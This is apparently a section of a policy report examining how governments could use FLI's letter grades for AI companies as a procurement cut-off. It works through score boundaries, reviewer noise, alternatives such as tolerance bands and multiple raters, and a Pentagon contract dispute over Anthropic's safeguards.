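Laws also influence the ratings. For its 2026 edition, FLI gave reviewers a summary of the relevant parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act, an Illinois law and the EU Code. It told them to use the summary as background and did not tie any grade to it. If a law required a minimum FLI grade, a company's compliance with other laws could help it qualify, and the grade would partly reflect what regulators already knew.

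### A worked example with FLI's scores

If a government bought AI only from companies that FLI graded C+ or better, the cut-off would be a score of 2.3, because the letters in FLI's results tables for December 2025 and July 2026 fit a rule of rounding each score down to the nearest grade. By the same rule, a B- starts at 2.7, a C at 2.0, a D+ at 1.3 and a D- at 0.7.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Letter | Nearest boundary |
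|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 below a B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 below a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.01 above a C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.02 above a D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 below a D- |

Five of the nine companies were within 0.05 points of a different letter grade. OpenAI would miss the contract by 0.02 points, and its lawyers could point out that the same score is listed as a C+ in the text of FLI's report.

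Google DeepMind could lose its C if one reviewer lowered a single domain grade. FLI does not say how many reviewers grade each domain, but suppose again that it is four. If one of them lowers one of Google DeepMind's grades by 0.3, for example from a C to a C-, the overall score falls by 0.3 / (4 × 6) = 0.0125, from 2.01 to 1.9975, which is a C-. FLI rounds its published scores, so the true score could be just high enough to still be a C after this change. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, two of them would have to lower a grade by 0.3 to have the same effect.

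We can also estimate how often a different panel would reach a different result by assuming that reviewers' grades for a company in a domain typically differ from their average by about half a point, and that their errors are independent. With 24 grades in all, the overall score has a standard error of 0.5 / √24, or about 0.10. If OpenAI's long-run average were 2.28, a new panel would still give it at least 2.3 about 42% of the time. The true standard error could be larger, because a strict reviewer may be strict in several domains. Nobody outside FLI can calculate it, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. FLI could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, and any buyer who wanted to use a cut-off should ask for this.

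The choice of pass mark would also have changed the number of eligible companies from one edition to the next.

| Minimum grade | July 2025 (7 companies graded) | December 2025 (8) | July 2026 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C+ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D+ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 4 |

A rule requiring a C+ would have admitted Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2025 but only Anthropic in July 2026. OpenAI's score had fallen by just 0.03, and the panel of reviewers had changed. With a single eligible supplier, the government would have had little power to bargain over price. Officials would probably have granted OpenAI an exemption, and other companies would then have asked for one too. A lower pass mark of D would have been no steadier, since three companies would have lost eligibility between December and July.

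### Ways to soften the cliff

A buyer could attach graded consequences to the score instead of setting a pass mark. Suppose it judges bids out of 100 points and gives 20 of them for safety, in proportion to the FLI score. Anthropic would get 12.4 of the 20, OpenAI 10.6 and Mistral 1.5. OpenAI would have lost only 0.14 points for its 0.03 fall in score. But Mistral could make up its 11-point deficit against Anthropic with a cheaper bid, so a company with an F could still win. Graded consequences also reward every small gain in score, which would give all companies a reason to work on raising their rating rather than improving safety. Under a pass mark, companies well above or below it have little reason to do this.

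Tolerance bands are better at preventing small changes from reversing a decision. A company might need 2.3 to qualify but lose its place only if it fell below 2.1. OpenAI would have qualified in December 2025 and kept its place with 2.28 in July 2026. This is unfair to newcomers, since a new company with the same score would be turned away. A small drop could still disqualify a company already near 2.1, though a company is less likely to fall that far by chance. The width of the band should depend on how noisy the scores are, which is another reason for FLI to publish the spread.

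Time to cure would let a company that falls short keep its existing contracts while it fixes the problem. This suits AI better than it suits bonds, because customers need months to change AI suppliers. But the buyer would struggle to tell when the problem was fixed. FLI's last three editions came five and seven months apart, so a three-month deadline could pass before FLI published another grade. The company would also look for the quickest fix. OpenAI needed to raise only one domain average, by 0.12, to reach 2.3, and it might do this with a new document. Meanwhile, customers would keep using a supplier that the buyer considered inadequate. After a serious incident, a buyer would need a way to suspend the contract at once.

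Using several sources of evidence makes one rater's mistake less important. Suppose three raters each wrongly fail a good company 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the good company loses the contract depends on how the buyer combines them:

| Rule | Chance of wrongly failing a good company |
|---|---|
| Pass all three ratings | 49% |
| Pass at least two | 10% |
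| Pass at least one | 1% |

The most lenient rule, which requires only one pass, has the opposite problem of letting bad companies through. If each of the three raters also wrongly passes a bad company 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, this rule would let that company through 49% of the time. Requiring two passes would reduce this to 10%, which looks like a sensible compromise if the ratings are independent. The AI ratings are not. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and it takes part of its record of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. A buyer that required grades from all three would partly be counting the same evidence again. The ratings also cover different companies, so a supplier might fail only because nobody had rated it.

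The buyer's own assessment would cover what grades leave out, such as how the buyer plans to use the model. A hospital and an advertising agency face different dangers from the same model. The finance reforms showed that a rule can require this judgment and still let people use ratings as one input. But a careful assessment takes skilled staff, and a small town or business may not have any. Such a buyer might copy the grade and write a paragraph to justify it. Suppliers would also have to answer many versions of the same questionnaire. A government could save work by sharing one assessment among all its agencies, but then a single mistake would affect every agency.

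An expiry date would keep a rule from relying on outdated grades. FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026, so by December the grades did not cover models or policies from the previous six months. A rule could exclude any grade more than a year old, or require a new assessment when a company releases a major new model. But grades could then expire before the rater updates them. In July 2026, FLI gave 15 September 2025 as the date of AI Lab Watch's latest update. If a buyer had accepted those scores for only six months, every company would have lost its eligibility in March 2026, whatever it had done. A rule with an expiry date therefore needs a fallback for when no new grade arrives.

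### The case for a hard floor

All of these options make the rule more complicated, and most give somebody more discretion. With a hard floor, companies know what score they have to reach, officials can apply the rule with little work, and the public can see whether officials have applied it. A hard floor is also harder to bargain over. A large AI company has the resources to argue for a longer cure period or a more generous reading of the evidence, and an official who depends on its product may want to agree. With a floor of 2.3, the official can refuse by pointing to the number.

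But the same company could put its effort into influencing the rater instead. A cut-off also has to rest on a rating accurate enough to justify the consequences of falling below it, and an average of expert opinions probably isn't accurate enough when five companies are so close to a boundary.

A strict cut-off makes more sense for a fact that anyone can check. For example, a government could refuse to buy a model unless outside experts had tested it before release, with a stated minimum of time and access. A company could dispute whether the requirement was wise, but it couldn't fail because one reviewer had a slightly lower opinion of it. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards might also work if repeated tests gave the same result. The government could then use FLI's grades to decide which suppliers needed closer attention, without making any contract automatically depend on them.

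### When buyers penalise caution

These options depend on the buyer wanting a safer supplier, but sometimes the buyer wants fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Defenders of the Pentagon could reply that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. Whoever is right, the contract gave companies a reason to drop limits that a safety rater might reward. FLI advised Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards on military use, so Anthropic could not fully satisfy both FLI and the Pentagon. The reviewers praised the company's limits on surveillance but criticised its "questionable military engagements".

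A minimum grade in purchasing rules would not resolve this conflict by itself. One office could require a C+ while another in the same government demanded that the supplier remove the safeguards that helped it earn that grade. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover the government's own contract terms as well as the supplier's grade. For example, it could bar agencies from rejecting a bidder for keeping a safeguard that counts toward the required grade. Military agencies, the buyers for whom the rule would matter most, would probably ask for an exemption.
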